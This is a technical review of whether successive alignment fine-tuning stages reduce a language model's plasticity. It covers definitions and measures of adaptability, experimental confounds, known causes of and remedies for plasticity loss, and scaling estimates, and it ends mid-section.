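# Does each added alignment fine-tuning stage reduce a language model's later adaptability?

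## Training stages, adaptability and how to measure it

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, in a text. Its behavior depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers train it in stages, each with its own data and objective. Each stage after the first starts from the checkpoint, or saved copy of the weights, that the previous stage produced. The later stages include most of what developers call alignment, which means training a model to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and give answers that people prefer.

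Researchers have known for more than two decades that neural networks can lose plasticity, the ability to learn new things, after long training. If alignment stages reduce plasticity, each stage makes the next harder, and a developer who finds a fault after several stages will have more trouble correcting the model. Otherwise, the number of stages is mostly a matter of cost. Published experiments use "plasticity" for several different measures, which need to be distinguished before the results can be interpreted.

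### The stages in order

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing time. The model learns most of its language and factual knowledge by predicting the next token across a huge mixture of web pages, code and academic papers. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI that was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The data, code and checkpoints for every training stage are public.

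Mid-training keeps the same next-token objective but switches to selected text. For Olmo 3, this meant 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, followed by another 50 or 100 billion tokens of long documents. The term has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines it as a phase between pretraining and post-training that uses less data than the former and more than the latter. The checkpoint at the end of mid-training is the base model. Olmo 3's base model has already been trained on instruction examples and written-out reasoning, which the Olmo team included in the mid-training mix to prepare for post-training.

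Everything after that is post-training, and a tuned model is any checkpoint that has had some of it. Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses. Instruction tuning, where each example pairs a request with a good answer, is the most common form. It changes the format and default style of the output, and with enough data it also adds skills.

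Preference tuning trains a model on judgements about which of two responses is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward model to those judgements and then trains the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces preference judgements with an automatic check, which rewards the model's correct attempts at tasks such as programming problems. Because the model has no example text to imitate, RLVR mostly strengthens what the model can already do some of the time.

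Domain adaptation is further training on the text or tasks of one field. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) adapted seven instruction-tuned models to law and medicine. They chose instruction-tuned models because organisations commonly adapt a third party's aligned model instead of going back to a base checkpoint. Those organisations can't undo any effect that earlier training stages had on the model's later learning.

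Developers use several stages because each supplies a training signal that the others lack. Imitation can teach behaviour the model never shows on its own, while reinforcement learning corrects mistakes that appear only when the model acts for itself. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, reports that too little SFT makes the later reinforcement learning stage expensive and unstable, while SFT that overfits limits how well the later stage generalises. An earlier stage can therefore spoil a later one, but whether it does depends on how the developer ran the earlier stage.

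Post-training chains have become long. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe an Amazon recipe with eight successive stages: SFT, then reinforcement learning for reasoning, coding and instruction following, then three stages for tool-using agents, and finally RLHF. They put the rewards that are hardest to game first, so that the model spends less time training on those it can game more easily. They note that this order does not protect earlier gains, because every stage updates the same weights. The model scored 67.8 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, after the coding-agent stage and 65.6 at the end of the chain.

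Some developers also repeat stages. The pipeline in *Limite 1B* (2026) starts with distillation (imitating a stronger model), followed by DPO and then reinforcement learning. It then alternates short SFT stages with more reinforcement learning, averaging the weights of several checkpoints in between. The SFT stages add new abilities, and the reinforcement learning refines them. This approach depends on the model still being able to learn new material by imitation after preference tuning and reinforcement learning.

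### Plasticity, forgetting, side damage and the alignment tax

A complaint that a tuned model "doesn't adapt well" can refer to at least four separate things.

Reduced plasticity can mean that a model learns a new task more slowly. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) defines plasticity loss as a decline in a model's ability to improve on new data under a fixed training budget. Reduced plasticity can also mean that the model reaches a lower final score on the new task. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) measures plasticity by a model's score on a task after fine-tuning on it. Slower learning and a lower final score often occur together, but one checkpoint can improve slowly and still reach the same score as another, or improve quickly at first and then stall.

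Forgetting concerns the old tasks. Thede and colleagues define it broadly, as any systematic drift from the starting model that harms its abilities, default behaviour or reliability in following instructions. The broad definition matters because standard tests can miss some of this harm. After training on legal data, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.4% higher on a standard knowledge test and 0.7% higher on a standard test of instruction following, but its multilingual robustness fell by 16.4%.

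Side damage is harm to unrelated abilities or beliefs that comes from learning something new. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents describing an invented state of affairs. Tuned models then began to accept fictions that the documents never mentioned, an effect the researchers call reality drift. For example, the tuned model Qwen3-14B gave a 3% probability that the Tyrell Corporation (a company in the film *Blade Runner*) is real before this training and 53% after it. The researchers also had each model choose between pairs drawn from 500 items, fitted a utility model to the choices and averaged |2P − 1|, where P is the fitted probability of preferring one item to the other. They scaled the result so that a model scores 0 if every P is 0.5 and 100 if every P is 0 or 1. Qwen3-14B's score fell from 65.3 to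 33.4 after the training.

There is no sharp line between forgetting and side damage, since a model that can no longer tell fact from fiction has also lost an ability. The difference is that side damage happens because the model applies the new lesson where it doesn't belong.

The alignment tax, a term used in many of the same discussions, differs from all four. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as the score on a general test suite before safety training minus the score after it. This loss of present ability can look just like forgetting, and *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) calls the result of nearly the same subtraction catastrophic forgetting. But the subtraction compares two checkpoints without training them further, so it can't show how either would respond to the next stage. Inferring that response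 from current scores is risky, because some of Han and colleagues' pretrained models that looked worse before fine-tuning came out better after it.

### Measures of adaptability

The most direct measure of learning speed is a probe task. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues paused the training of small models at regular points, copied the checkpoint and trained the copy on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, a language absent from the main training. Every 95 steps they recorded the validation loss, which is the prediction error on text held back from training. Then they threw the copy away and resumed the original run. The area under the loss curve sums up the whole episode in a number, and a smaller area means that the error fell earlier or further. They report the change relative to the first probe:

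100 × (area after cycle *k* ÷ area after cycle 1 − 1)

A positive figure means that the model adapts worse than it did before. A weakness of the area measure is that a head start also improves it. Models probed just after training on English did consistently better on Vietnamese than models probed just after Japanese, which reflects transfer between languages more than any change in the ability to learn.

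The final score after a fixed budget is simpler, and it's what most developers care about. It contains the head start too, and it ignores how the model got there. The gain over the starting score removes the head start but penalises any model that was already good. Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, try to repair this by dividing the reduction in loss after *k* training steps by the loss at the start:

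(starting loss − expected loss after *k* steps) ÷ starting loss

A checkpoint close to convergence can't improve much in absolute terms, but it may still remove as large a share of its remaining error as a fresh one. Measuring improvement as a share of remaining error is therefore sensible, but it works less neatly for language than for the small problems it was tested on, because no model can predict real text perfectly and so part of the starting loss can never be removed.

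Measuring adaptability by final score can give a very different result from measuring it by improvement. Suppose a developer trains a tuned model and its base model on the same new task with the same budget. The tuned model improves from 70 to 74 points out of 100, while the base model improves from 40 to 72.

| Invented example | Tuned model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting score | 70 | 40 |
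| Final score | 74 | 72 |
| Gain | 4 | 32 |
| Average score during training, if both rise in a straight line | 72 | 56 |
| Share of the missing points recovered | 13% | 53% |

The base model is eight times as adaptable when measured by gain, but the tuned model has the higher final score and is ahead throughout the run. Dividing each model's gain by the points it was missing at the start favors the base model if 100 is attainable, but favors the tuned model if the highest attainable score is below about 74.3. For example, if wrong answer keys limited scores to 74, the tuned model would have gained all the points available to it and the base model 94% of them. The tuned model's final score of 74 is enough to choose which model to deploy. Determining whether tuning damaged the capacity to learn would require the learning curves, a longer run and a harder test.

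Another measure compares how much the rest of each model has changed once two models have learned the new material about equally well. Heavier training tends to teach a model more but also do more damage elsewhere, so without this matching, a method that leaves the rest of the model intact may look better only because it taught the model less.

### What can imitate a loss of plasticity

The ceiling in the invented example is a common problem in practice. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) defines a saturated benchmark as one where the top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score observed. A tuned model that starts near that level will show a small gain whatever its plasticity. A similar problem arises in reinforcement learning, where Chang and colleagues discard prompts that the model already solves because it has little to learn from them. The same prompts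 can therefore provide plenty of useful signal for a base model and very little for a tuned one.

Prior exposure is harder to detect. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) compared a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with variants that other groups had tuned for reasoning. The tuned variants' published scores were 27 points higher on average. They then briefly trained every model, including the base model, on the benchmark itself with reinforcement learning, first using one labelled example and then the unlabelled questions, with a reward for agreeing with the majority of the model's own answers. After this training, the gap almost disappeared.

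The tuned models gained far less than the base model from the same short course of training, but that may not mean they are less adaptable. Wang and Heckel think the base model already had most of the reasoning ability but was unfamiliar with the task, while the other models had become familiar with it during tuning. They suspect that task familiarity also explains an earlier finding that further RLVR helps base models a great deal and already-tuned ones hardly at all. Familiarity doesn't explain every difference, though, because models distilled from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 kept their lead after the short course.

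Exposure to test items can also distort the base model's results. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports base models that reproduce complete benchmark questions and their reference answers from memory. Such a model starts with too high a score and shows too small a gain, which would hide a real loss of plasticity in its fine-tuned version. *LeakScale* (2026) tests the effect of exposure experimentally by assigning matched groups of test items to exposed and unexposed arms, training both and measuring the difference in score. This avoids comparing a trained model with an untrained one, and plasticity experiments could use the same design with little change.

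The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, may be the easiest of the three to get wrong. In theory, the sharper the curvature of the loss around the starting point, the smaller the steps should be. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, tested this on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights frozen. They compared it with nine variants proposed as improvements. Some variants started at points with sharper curvature and worked best at lower rates, in one case ten times lower. After proper tuning, the best results of all ten methods were within 1–2% of one another. Of 64 earlier studies they checked, 46 had used a single fixed rate.

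Zhu (2026), in *A Shared Learning Rate Is Not a Neutral Control*, found something similar in distillation. Training a small model on all tokens beat training it on a selected 5% of them by 10.1 points at one learning rate and by 5.1 points at half that rate, with the data and budget unchanged. Neither experiment compares base with tuned checkpoints, so applying this result to them is an inference, though it seems a safe one. A tuned checkpoint is a different starting point, very likely with different curvature around it, so it may look slow or unstable only because it was trained at a rate that suits the base model. The Olmo team routinely searched for a suitable learning rate separately at the SFT and DPO stages.

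### Weight updates and grafting

Final scores can't show whether a problem lies in the new lesson or in the weights that received it. One technique can pull the two apart. A weight update is the difference between a model's weights after a piece of training and its weights before it, a long list of numbers to add or subtract. Grafting means learning an update on one checkpoint and adding it to another checkpoint of the same model. Nutter and colleagues learn the update on the base model and add it to the tuned one:

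grafted model = tuned weights + update learned on the base model

The tuned weights are the base weights plus everything that post-training changed, so the sum treats the new lesson and post-training as independent additions. This only approximates teaching the lesson first and then running post-training as usual, because post-training would have changed the weights differently after the lesson. If the graft does less harm than training the tuned model directly, at least part of the harm from direct training comes from training through the tuned weights.

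Their experiment with five false facts on Qwen3-14B makes the comparison at equal learning. They stopped direct training at the first point where the model believed the facts as firmly as the grafted model did:

| | Belief in the false facts | General ability | Decisiveness of preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.8 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
| Direct training, stopped early | 84.2 | 66.3 | 33.1 |
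| Graft | 81.8 | 78.1 | 60.1 |

Matching matters because grafts sometimes teach the model less. In a separate experiment on Llama-3.3-70B, the graft kept preferences far more decisive than direct training did (73.3 against 41.6), but the model showed the intended behaviour much less (42.5 against 74.6), so its greater decisiveness is hard to interpret. On Qwen3-14B, the damage remains after matching. The tuned model still learned the material readily, and belief in the false facts reached 92.8 when direct training ran to its end. A test of learning speed or final score would therefore have missed the damage.

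### What a fair test must hold constant

To test whether an alignment stage lowers plasticity, an experimenter has to train checkpoints from before and after that stage on something new and keep four things equal.

Both checkpoints must be given the same data in the same format, and the data must be equally new to both. Formatting alone can bias the result, because a base model may never have been trained on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. For this reason, Nutter and colleagues trained the base model in the tuned model's chat format in one of their experiments.

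The models being compared must be trained for the same number of steps and tokens, and training should last long enough for their learning curves to flatten or cross. In the invented example, the base model was still improving when training ended.

Each checkpoint needs its own learning rate, tuned on held-out data that plays no part in the final score. Before every task, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues reset the optimizer, the algorithm that keeps a running memory of past steps, so leftover memory can't explain their results. But they tuned their learning rates on fresh models, and those rates may suit heavily trained models less well.

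The total number of training tokens is the easiest condition to overlook. A tuned model has trained for longer than its base model, and long training may itself lower plasticity through changes in the network unrelated to alignment. Experiments therefore need a control trained on the same amount of ordinary text. Nutter and colleagues built one for their mid-training experiment by replacing every synthetic document with generic web text of the same length, then running identical post-training on both versions. For an alignment stage, the equivalent control is a base model that continues training on ordinary text for as many tokens as the stage used before it is trained on the new task.

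The experimenter also has to decide how to count those tokens. The SFT data in Rufus-Air came to 44.5 billion tokens, but only the 27 billion in the model's own turns counted towards the training objective. A control matched to the first figure would be about two thirds larger than one matched to the second. In reinforcement learning, the model generates the training text, so its length isn't known until the run is over.

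## How neural networks lose the ability to learn

Psychology researchers showed around 2000 that long training can make small neural networks worse at learning. Deep-learning researchers took up the problem about twenty years later, partly because they wanted to keep updating old networks instead of training new ones.

### Warm starts and long task sequences

When new data arrive, a developer can continue training the existing network (a warm start) or start again from random weights. *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (Ash and Adams, 2019) compared the two. An 18-layer image classifier was trained on half of the training images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and then on the full set. A second network of the same design trained on the full set from the start. Both fitted their training images about equally well, but the warm-started network did worse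 on images held back from training. With plain gradient descent, it classified 51.7% of them correctly, against 56.2% for the fresh network. With Adam, a widely used optimizer, the figures were 74.4% and 78.0%. Even a few passes through the half set reduced later accuracy somewhat. Certain learning rates and batch sizes closed the gap, but then the warm-started network took about as long to train as a fresh one.

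The harm from a warm start depended on the amount of new data. When Ash and Adams moved a network from one image collection to another, the warm start often helped if the second collection was small, but this advantage tended to disappear as the second collection grew. Alignment stages use far less data than pretraining, so they resemble the case where a warm start often helped.

*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) tested much longer sequences. Each of its thousands of tasks required a network to tell apart two classes of photographs, such as cats and houses, from the 1,000 classes in the ImageNet collection. For each task, the network trained on 1,200 images, going through them 250 times, and then classified 200 new ones. The pairs came in random order, so later tasks were no harder than earlier ones, and a falling score meant that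 the network was learning less well. Networks classified up to 88% of the new images correctly on the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did only slightly better than a linear classifier, or worse, depending on the learning rate. According to the paper, the loss is often severe over many tasks but may not occur at all over a few. Even the eight-stage Rufus-Air recipe is short by comparison.

Researchers use "loss of plasticity" to mean either worse generalisation, as in the warm-start experiment, or trouble fitting new training data. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, use only the second meaning, and say that a network has lost plasticity if it can't optimise its objective as effectively as a network with random weights. A pretrained language model would rarely fail that test, because the random network would have to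 learn language before it could learn the new task. For language models, comparing a checkpoint with an earlier checkpoint of the same model is more informative.

### The proposed causes

Dohare and colleagues point out that the learning algorithm stays the same from the first task to the last, and only the weights change. Researchers have therefore looked for useful properties that random initial weights have and heavily trained weights lack.

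Weights start small and tend to grow during training, which can make a network less able to learn. The Adam optimiser limits each update to roughly the learning rate, so large weights are harder to change. A step of 0.001 changes a weight of 0.01 by a tenth but a weight of 1 by only a thousandth. *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (2023) traces this explanation to earlier work by Dohare's group. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network to a standard mean and spread, can have a similar effect. If all the weights feeding a normalised layer grow tenfold, the rescaling cancels the growth and the output stays the same, but a step of fixed size has about a tenth of its former effect. Large weights can also saturate attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token influences the next prediction. Once nearly all the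 attention goes to one token, small changes in the weights barely alter the output.

Units can also stop responding. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero when their combined input is negative. If a unit's input is negative on every example, no gradient (the signal that training uses to adjust weights) flows back through it, and its incoming weights stop changing. Such a unit is called dead. In one of Dohare and colleagues' experiments, up to a quarter of the units were dead after 800 tasks. In 2024, Lyle and colleagues observed the process by reshuffling the labels that a network had memorised. At first, training mainly reduced the network's confidence in the old answers. Updates in this phase tended to push a unit's input in the same direction on every example, which left many units dead, though some recovered later. Other units ended up acting as linear functions, which still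 pass gradients but add little to what the network can represent. Language models mostly use smoother functions than ReLU, and their units become nearly inactive rather than completely dead.

A third possible cause is redundancy among units. The effective rank of a layer is roughly the number of independent features it supplies to the next layer. Gradient descent tends to find low-rank solutions, which may work well for the current task. But Dohare and colleagues argue that these solutions are a bad starting point for the next task, because most units then provide little information of their own. Each further task can lower the rank again.

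The remaining candidate is the curvature of the loss around the current weights, which differs from one direction to another. Researchers call the largest curvature the sharpness. On a simple bowl-shaped loss, gradient descent with learning rate η reduces the error along a direction of curvature λ as follows:

error after *k* steps = starting error × (1 − ηλ)^*k*

Training diverges if the learning rate η times the curvature λ exceeds 2 in any direction, so the sharpest direction limits the learning rate for all the others. Suppose the sharpest direction has a curvature of 100 and the learning rate is 0.01. After 1,000 steps, the error along a direction with a curvature of 1 is almost gone, while 90% of the error remains along a direction with a curvature of 0.01. Learning therefore slows if the sharpest direction gets sharper or many other directions become flat.

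There is evidence for both changes. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, took two copies of a randomly initialized network, trained one on a changing task, and moved the other's weights in random directions by steps of the same length. The loss became sharper around both, but curvature in the sharpest directions grew much faster in the trained copy. Lewandowski, Tanaka and colleagues (2023), in *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity*, counted how many directions had meaningful curvature at the start of each new task, and the count fell as networks lost plasticity. Prakash, He and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, found a similar decline on the ImageNet tasks. Many directions had curvature clearly different from zero at task 50, but only a few did by task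 300.

### Why researchers accept no single cause

Weight size, dormant units, feature rank and sharpness have all failed as general explanations of plasticity loss. Lyle and colleagues (2023) trained 128 reinforcement learning agents and found that the correlations with plasticity loss changed sign from one problem to another. Agents with larger weights lost more plasticity on CIFAR-10 photographs but slightly less on handwritten digits. The correlations for feature rank and dormant units also reversed, depending on how the task gave rewards.

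Lewandowski and colleagues used a penalty to keep a network's feature rank high, but the network still lost plasticity. In another of their networks, the rank fell while the network kept learning new tasks well. Sharpness also has a counterexample. The 2024 survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that resetting parts of a network worked better than using an optimizer designed to find flatter regions, even though the resets left the curvature significantly higher.

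These measures also predict later accuracy poorly. In *Local Redundancy*, Cheng (2026) trained an image network on 3,000 tasks in a row and tested how well each measure predicted accuracy on the next ten tasks, after removing the overall trend. The correlation was 0.046 for weight size and 0.034 for dormant units. Cheng's own measure, based on how strongly the network's gradients respond to random labels, did best at 0.089, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation.

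In their 2024 paper, Lyle and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms can each cause plasticity loss independently, so blocking one does not stop the others. Prakash and colleagues see the older explanations as different aspects of a single process, the collapse of curvature. The two views overlap, because Lyle and colleagues also found that networks damaged in different ways ended up alike: gradients from different examples interfered with one another. Different mechanisms may therefore produce much the same damaged state, which would explain why no single measurement detects it reliably.

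### Plasticity loss in GPT-style models

Most of this evidence comes from image classification and simulated control. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues looked for the effect in GPT-style language models trained on real text. They built eight models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting the table that turns tokens into vectors. Each model trained on English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian in that order, with 5 billion tokens per language, then repeated the cycle. The longest runs lasted 48 cycles, or 1.9 trillion tokens. The researchers ran the Vietnamese probe after every cycle.

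Every model eventually became worse at learning Vietnamese, and the small models generally did so sooner. The 5M and 12M models started getting worse right after the first cycle, but the 83M model did so only after the seventh. Larger models improved at first, because learning other languages helps with Vietnamese. The area under the loss curve fell by 0.5% for the 53M model and by more than 1.5% for the 314M model before rising.

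The effect is small, and the language that came just before the probe could matter as much. For the 5M model, the area was 1.7% larger after Russian than after English. To locate the turning points, the researchers probed only after Chinese, German and Russian, which help with Vietnamese to a similar degree, and averaged over three neighbouring probes.

The turning point called the onset of plasticity loss is also where the model learns Vietnamese best. The 27M model reached it after 80 billion tokens, or 16 tasks of 5 billion tokens, each in one language. It didn't fall behind its first-cycle result until 320 billion tokens, so a model can be well past its onset and still learn better than it did early in training.

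Plasticity loss also appeared without switching between languages. The researchers trained the three models of up to 27M parameters on a constant mixture of all eight languages, and all three eventually deteriorated. The 27M model took 475 billion tokens to perform worse than it had on its first probe. It may have declined more slowly than it did on the language cycle, but the baselines differ because the first probe came after 5 billion tokens of the mixture and after 40 billion tokens of the cycle.

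None of the internal measurements followed the decline consistently. In the 53M model, the average weight grew through the first seven cycles while learning was still improving. In the 106M model, it shrank between the eighth and twentieth cycles, after learning had begun to worsen. The researchers counted a unit as dormant if its average activity was at most 1% of the average for its layer. More than 95% of the units in one layer of the 53M model became dormant, as did nearly 80% in one layer of the 106M model. But the 12M model, which deteriorated more than either, had no increase in dormant units after the fifth cycle.

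Results for the attention heads, the separate attention units within a layer, were equally mixed. Some heads collapsed, meaning they concentrated on very few tokens, while others spread their attention almost evenly. The share of collapsed heads rose with training in the 53M model but fell in the 106M model.

### The scaling law and the size of alignment stages

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fitted a power law to the eight onsets:

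*T* = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × *P*^0.8269

Here *T* is the number of 5-billion-token tasks before the onset and *P* is the number of parameters outside the embedding table.

| Model | Observed onset (tasks) | Onset from the fitted law (tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| 5M | 6 | 4 |
| 12M | 6 | 9 |
| 27M | 16 | 19 |
| 39M | 18 | 25 |
| 53M | 54 | 32 |
| 83M | 54 | 46 |
| 106M | 62 | 56 |
| 314M | 118 | 138 |

For a model with 1 billion parameters, *P*^0.8269 is about 27.7 million, which puts the onset of plasticity loss at 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. For a model seven times as large, onset comes about 5 times later (7^0.8269), at about 1,800 tasks or 9 trillion tokens. Doubling a model's size multiplies the time to onset by 1.77. The researchers conclude that scale delays plasticity loss, with diminishing returns, but doesn't prevent it.

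Published alignment stages are tiny compared with these numbers. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives token counts for two open models. SmolLM3, with about 3 billion parameters, was trained on 11.2 trillion tokens in pretraining and mid-training, then 37.5 billion in post-training. Olmo 3, with 7 billion parameters, was trained on about 6.1 trillion and then 45 billion. Rufus-Air's SFT stage is of similar size to these post-training stages. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a larger stage, a mid-training run of about 100 billion tokens from reasoning and instruction datasets. Its developers report that the size of the weights stayed constant throughout, so at least one suspected cause of plasticity loss was absent.

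| Training | Tokens | Equivalent tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 post-training | 37.5 billion | 7.5 |
| Rufus-Air SFT | 44.5 billion | 9 |
| Olmo 3 post-training | 45 billion | 9 |
| EngGPT2 mid-training | about 100 billion | 20 |
| Fitted onset, 1B parameters | 1.8 trillion | 360 |
| Fitted onset, 7B parameters | 9 trillion | 1,800 |

If large models follow anything like this law, alignment stages are far too short to cause much plasticity loss of this kind. Olmo 3's training before alignment is about two thirds of the 9 trillion tokens, and its post-training adds half a percent. Developers often go through SFT data more than once, and reinforcement learning adds text that the model generates, but even ten times as many tokens would be only 5%. Most of the loss, if there is any, would already be in the base model. Under this law, a 3-billion-parameter model would start losing plasticity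 at about 4.5 trillion tokens, which SmolLM3 passed long before its post-training began.

The exact figures are very uncertain because they are extrapolated from models with at most 314 million parameters. The 95% confidence interval for the line fitted to the eight published onsets is about 0.8 to 4.2 trillion tokens at 1 billion parameters and 2.4 to 34 trillion at 7 billion. The evidence for diminishing returns is also weak, because the interval for the exponent, 0.58 to 1.08, includes 1.

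The choice of curve matters even more. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also tried a curve in which the onset rises with the logarithm of model size. Its typical error in predicting left-out models was 25 tasks, against 18 for the power law. At 7 billion parameters, it puts the onset at 0.9 trillion tokens, a tenth of the power law's estimate. The power law agrees better with another group's results on fine-tuning after long pretraining. But Olmo 3's 45 billion tokens would be only 5% of even the lower estimate, so the comparison with alignment stages would hold even if the power law were far off.

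A bigger uncertainty is whether alignment data affect a model in the same way, token for token, as web text. The law comes from training on broad text in eight languages with a single objective. Alignment data are narrower, and the objective changes from stage to stage. Ash and Adams found harm after only a few passes through a small dataset, so a short stage can do damage that a token count would not predict.

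How suddenly the task changes also matters. In 2024, Lyle and colleagues found that a network kept learning almost normally when they replaced 1% of its labels at a time, but deteriorated much faster when they replaced 10% at a time. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) likewise finds that plasticity loss is less of a problem when tasks change gradually. Instruction tuning still trains the model to predict text, so it's probably a milder change than random relabelling. It's harder to judge how abrupt the move from imitation to reinforcement learning is.

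Reinforcement learning can also change its own training data, because the data depend on what the model does. Dohare and colleagues used PPO, an algorithm that developers also use for RLHF, to train a simulated ant-like robot to walk. The task never changed, yet performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and by 20 million steps the robot failed every time. Language models are much larger and usually have far shorter reinforcement learning runs, so they may not fail in the same way, but the result is a reason to measure their plasticity after a reinforcement learning stage.

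Finally, learning Vietnamese from 5 billion tokens differs a lot from learning from the next alignment stage. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the Olmo 3 recipe up to preference tuning, uses about 2.15 million examples for SFT and then only 150,000 to 260,000 response pairs for DPO. *Stability Does Not Mirror Plasticity* (2026) treats plasticity loss over long task sequences separately from the effects of a single fine-tuning step. An alignment stage could therefore make the next one harder for reasons unrelated to this slow decline.

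### How the standard remedies work

Most remedies restore some property of fresh weights while trying to keep what the network has learned. Dohare and colleagues' method, continual backpropagation, resets a few of the least useful units during ordinary training. It keeps a running estimate of each unit's usefulness:

new utility = 0.99 × old utility + 0.01 × size of the unit's output × total size of its outgoing weights

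From time to time, the algorithm picks the unit with the lowest utility in a layer and gives it new random incoming weights. It sets the outgoing weights to zero so that the new unit doesn't affect the network's output at first. Those zero weights also give the new unit the lowest utility, so the algorithm doesn't reset it again for a set number of updates.

Continual backpropagation, a training algorithm that resets some of a network's units, does so rarely. In an experiment with CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, it replaced about one of the last layer's 512 units every 200 updates. The network received the classes five at a time. With standard training, it ended up 5% less accurate than a network retrained from scratch, and continual backpropagation eliminated this gap. Researchers have also reset neurons in language models to repair the effects of excessive supervised fine-tuning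 (SFT).

Shrink-and-perturb, which Ash and Adams proposed for warm starts, changes every weight before a new round of training:

new weight = λ × old weight + random noise, with λ between 0 and 1

In a simple ReLU network with *L* layers, multiplying the weights by λ multiplies the output scores by λ^*L*. The ranking of the classes stays the same, but the network becomes less confident. With λ = 0.6 and three layers, for example, the scores fall to 22% of their original size. This increases the loss and gradients on old examples, which keeps the new examples from dominating the updates. The noise can also make dead units active again. When Ash and Adams added CIFAR-10 images in batches of 1,000, a λ of 0.6 gave the same accuracy as retraining from scratch each time and trained much faster.

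This may not carry over well to language models. A classifier needs only its top choice to be right, but a language model generates text from the whole probability distribution, so a loss of confidence could change its output a lot. Dohare and colleagues also found that adding too much noise made plasticity loss worse, while adding too little had no effect.

Weight decay is the simplest remedy, and language-model developers already use it. It pulls the weights slightly towards zero at each training step, which keeps them from growing so large that normal-sized updates have little effect. In Dohare and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, a penalty on large weights kept performance improving over at least 5,000 tasks. On another problem it only partly helped, because units kept dying and the feature rank kept falling. Weight decay also didn't close Ash and Adams's warm-start gap.

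In 2024, Lyle and colleagues got their best results by combining a weight penalty with layer normalisation, and their networks tended to improve over a sequence of 20 tasks. But Dohare and colleagues found that a different kind of normalisation made plasticity loss worse in the long run. One possible reason is that the weights of a normalised network can grow if nothing limits them, and each update then has less effect.

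Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained models with layer normalisation and a weight decay of 0.1, a common value for language models, but the models still lost plasticity. Stronger weight decay might work better, since Han and colleagues found that more weight decay during pretraining can make a language model easier to fine-tune.

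## How longer pretraining changes later fine-tuning

Experiments on the first transition, from pretraining to fine-tuning, show that a base model with lower loss and better benchmark scores is not always a better starting point for fine-tuning. Developers usually choose which base model to post-train by these measures, on the assumption that it is.

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, tested how longer pretraining affects fine-tuning on OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters whose developers released checkpoints from different points in pretraining. They used six checkpoints, pretrained on 0.04 to 3.1 trillion tokens, and fine-tuned each to imitate the preferred answers in Anthropic-HH, a set of 180,000 instructions, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. For each checkpoint, they tried seven learning rates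 and kept the one that produced the best score on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares a model's answers with those of a reference model.

Before fine-tuning, checkpoints with more pretraining always scored better. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse on AlpacaEval than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, and 2% worse on ARC, a set of school science questions. This put it about level with a checkpoint that had half as much pretraining. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. The name is strong for a drop of 2 or 3%, but it is surprising that extra pretraining made the fine-tuned model worse at all.

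The effect didn't appear everywhere. When the researchers taught OLMo-1B to handle images, its score on image tasks kept rising with longer pretraining, though some language scores fell. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model showed no decline up to 3 trillion tokens, but it may not have trained for long enough. OLMo-1B began to decline at about 2,500 tokens per parameter, and at the same ratio the larger model would begin to decline at about 17.5 trillion tokens. *EvoLM* (2025) contrasts the decline with earlier work by Gadre and colleagues, who found that heavily pretrained models scale reliably on downstream tasks. The two findings are compatible, since Gadre and colleagues mostly evaluated models that had no post-training.

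Springer and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the OLMo-1B result, which is that all six checkpoints came from one run in which the learning rate fell over time. The later checkpoints therefore differed from the earlier ones in both the amount of pretraining and the learning rate. The evidence for a decline after fine-tuning also comes mainly from the last checkpoint.

### Progressive sensitivity

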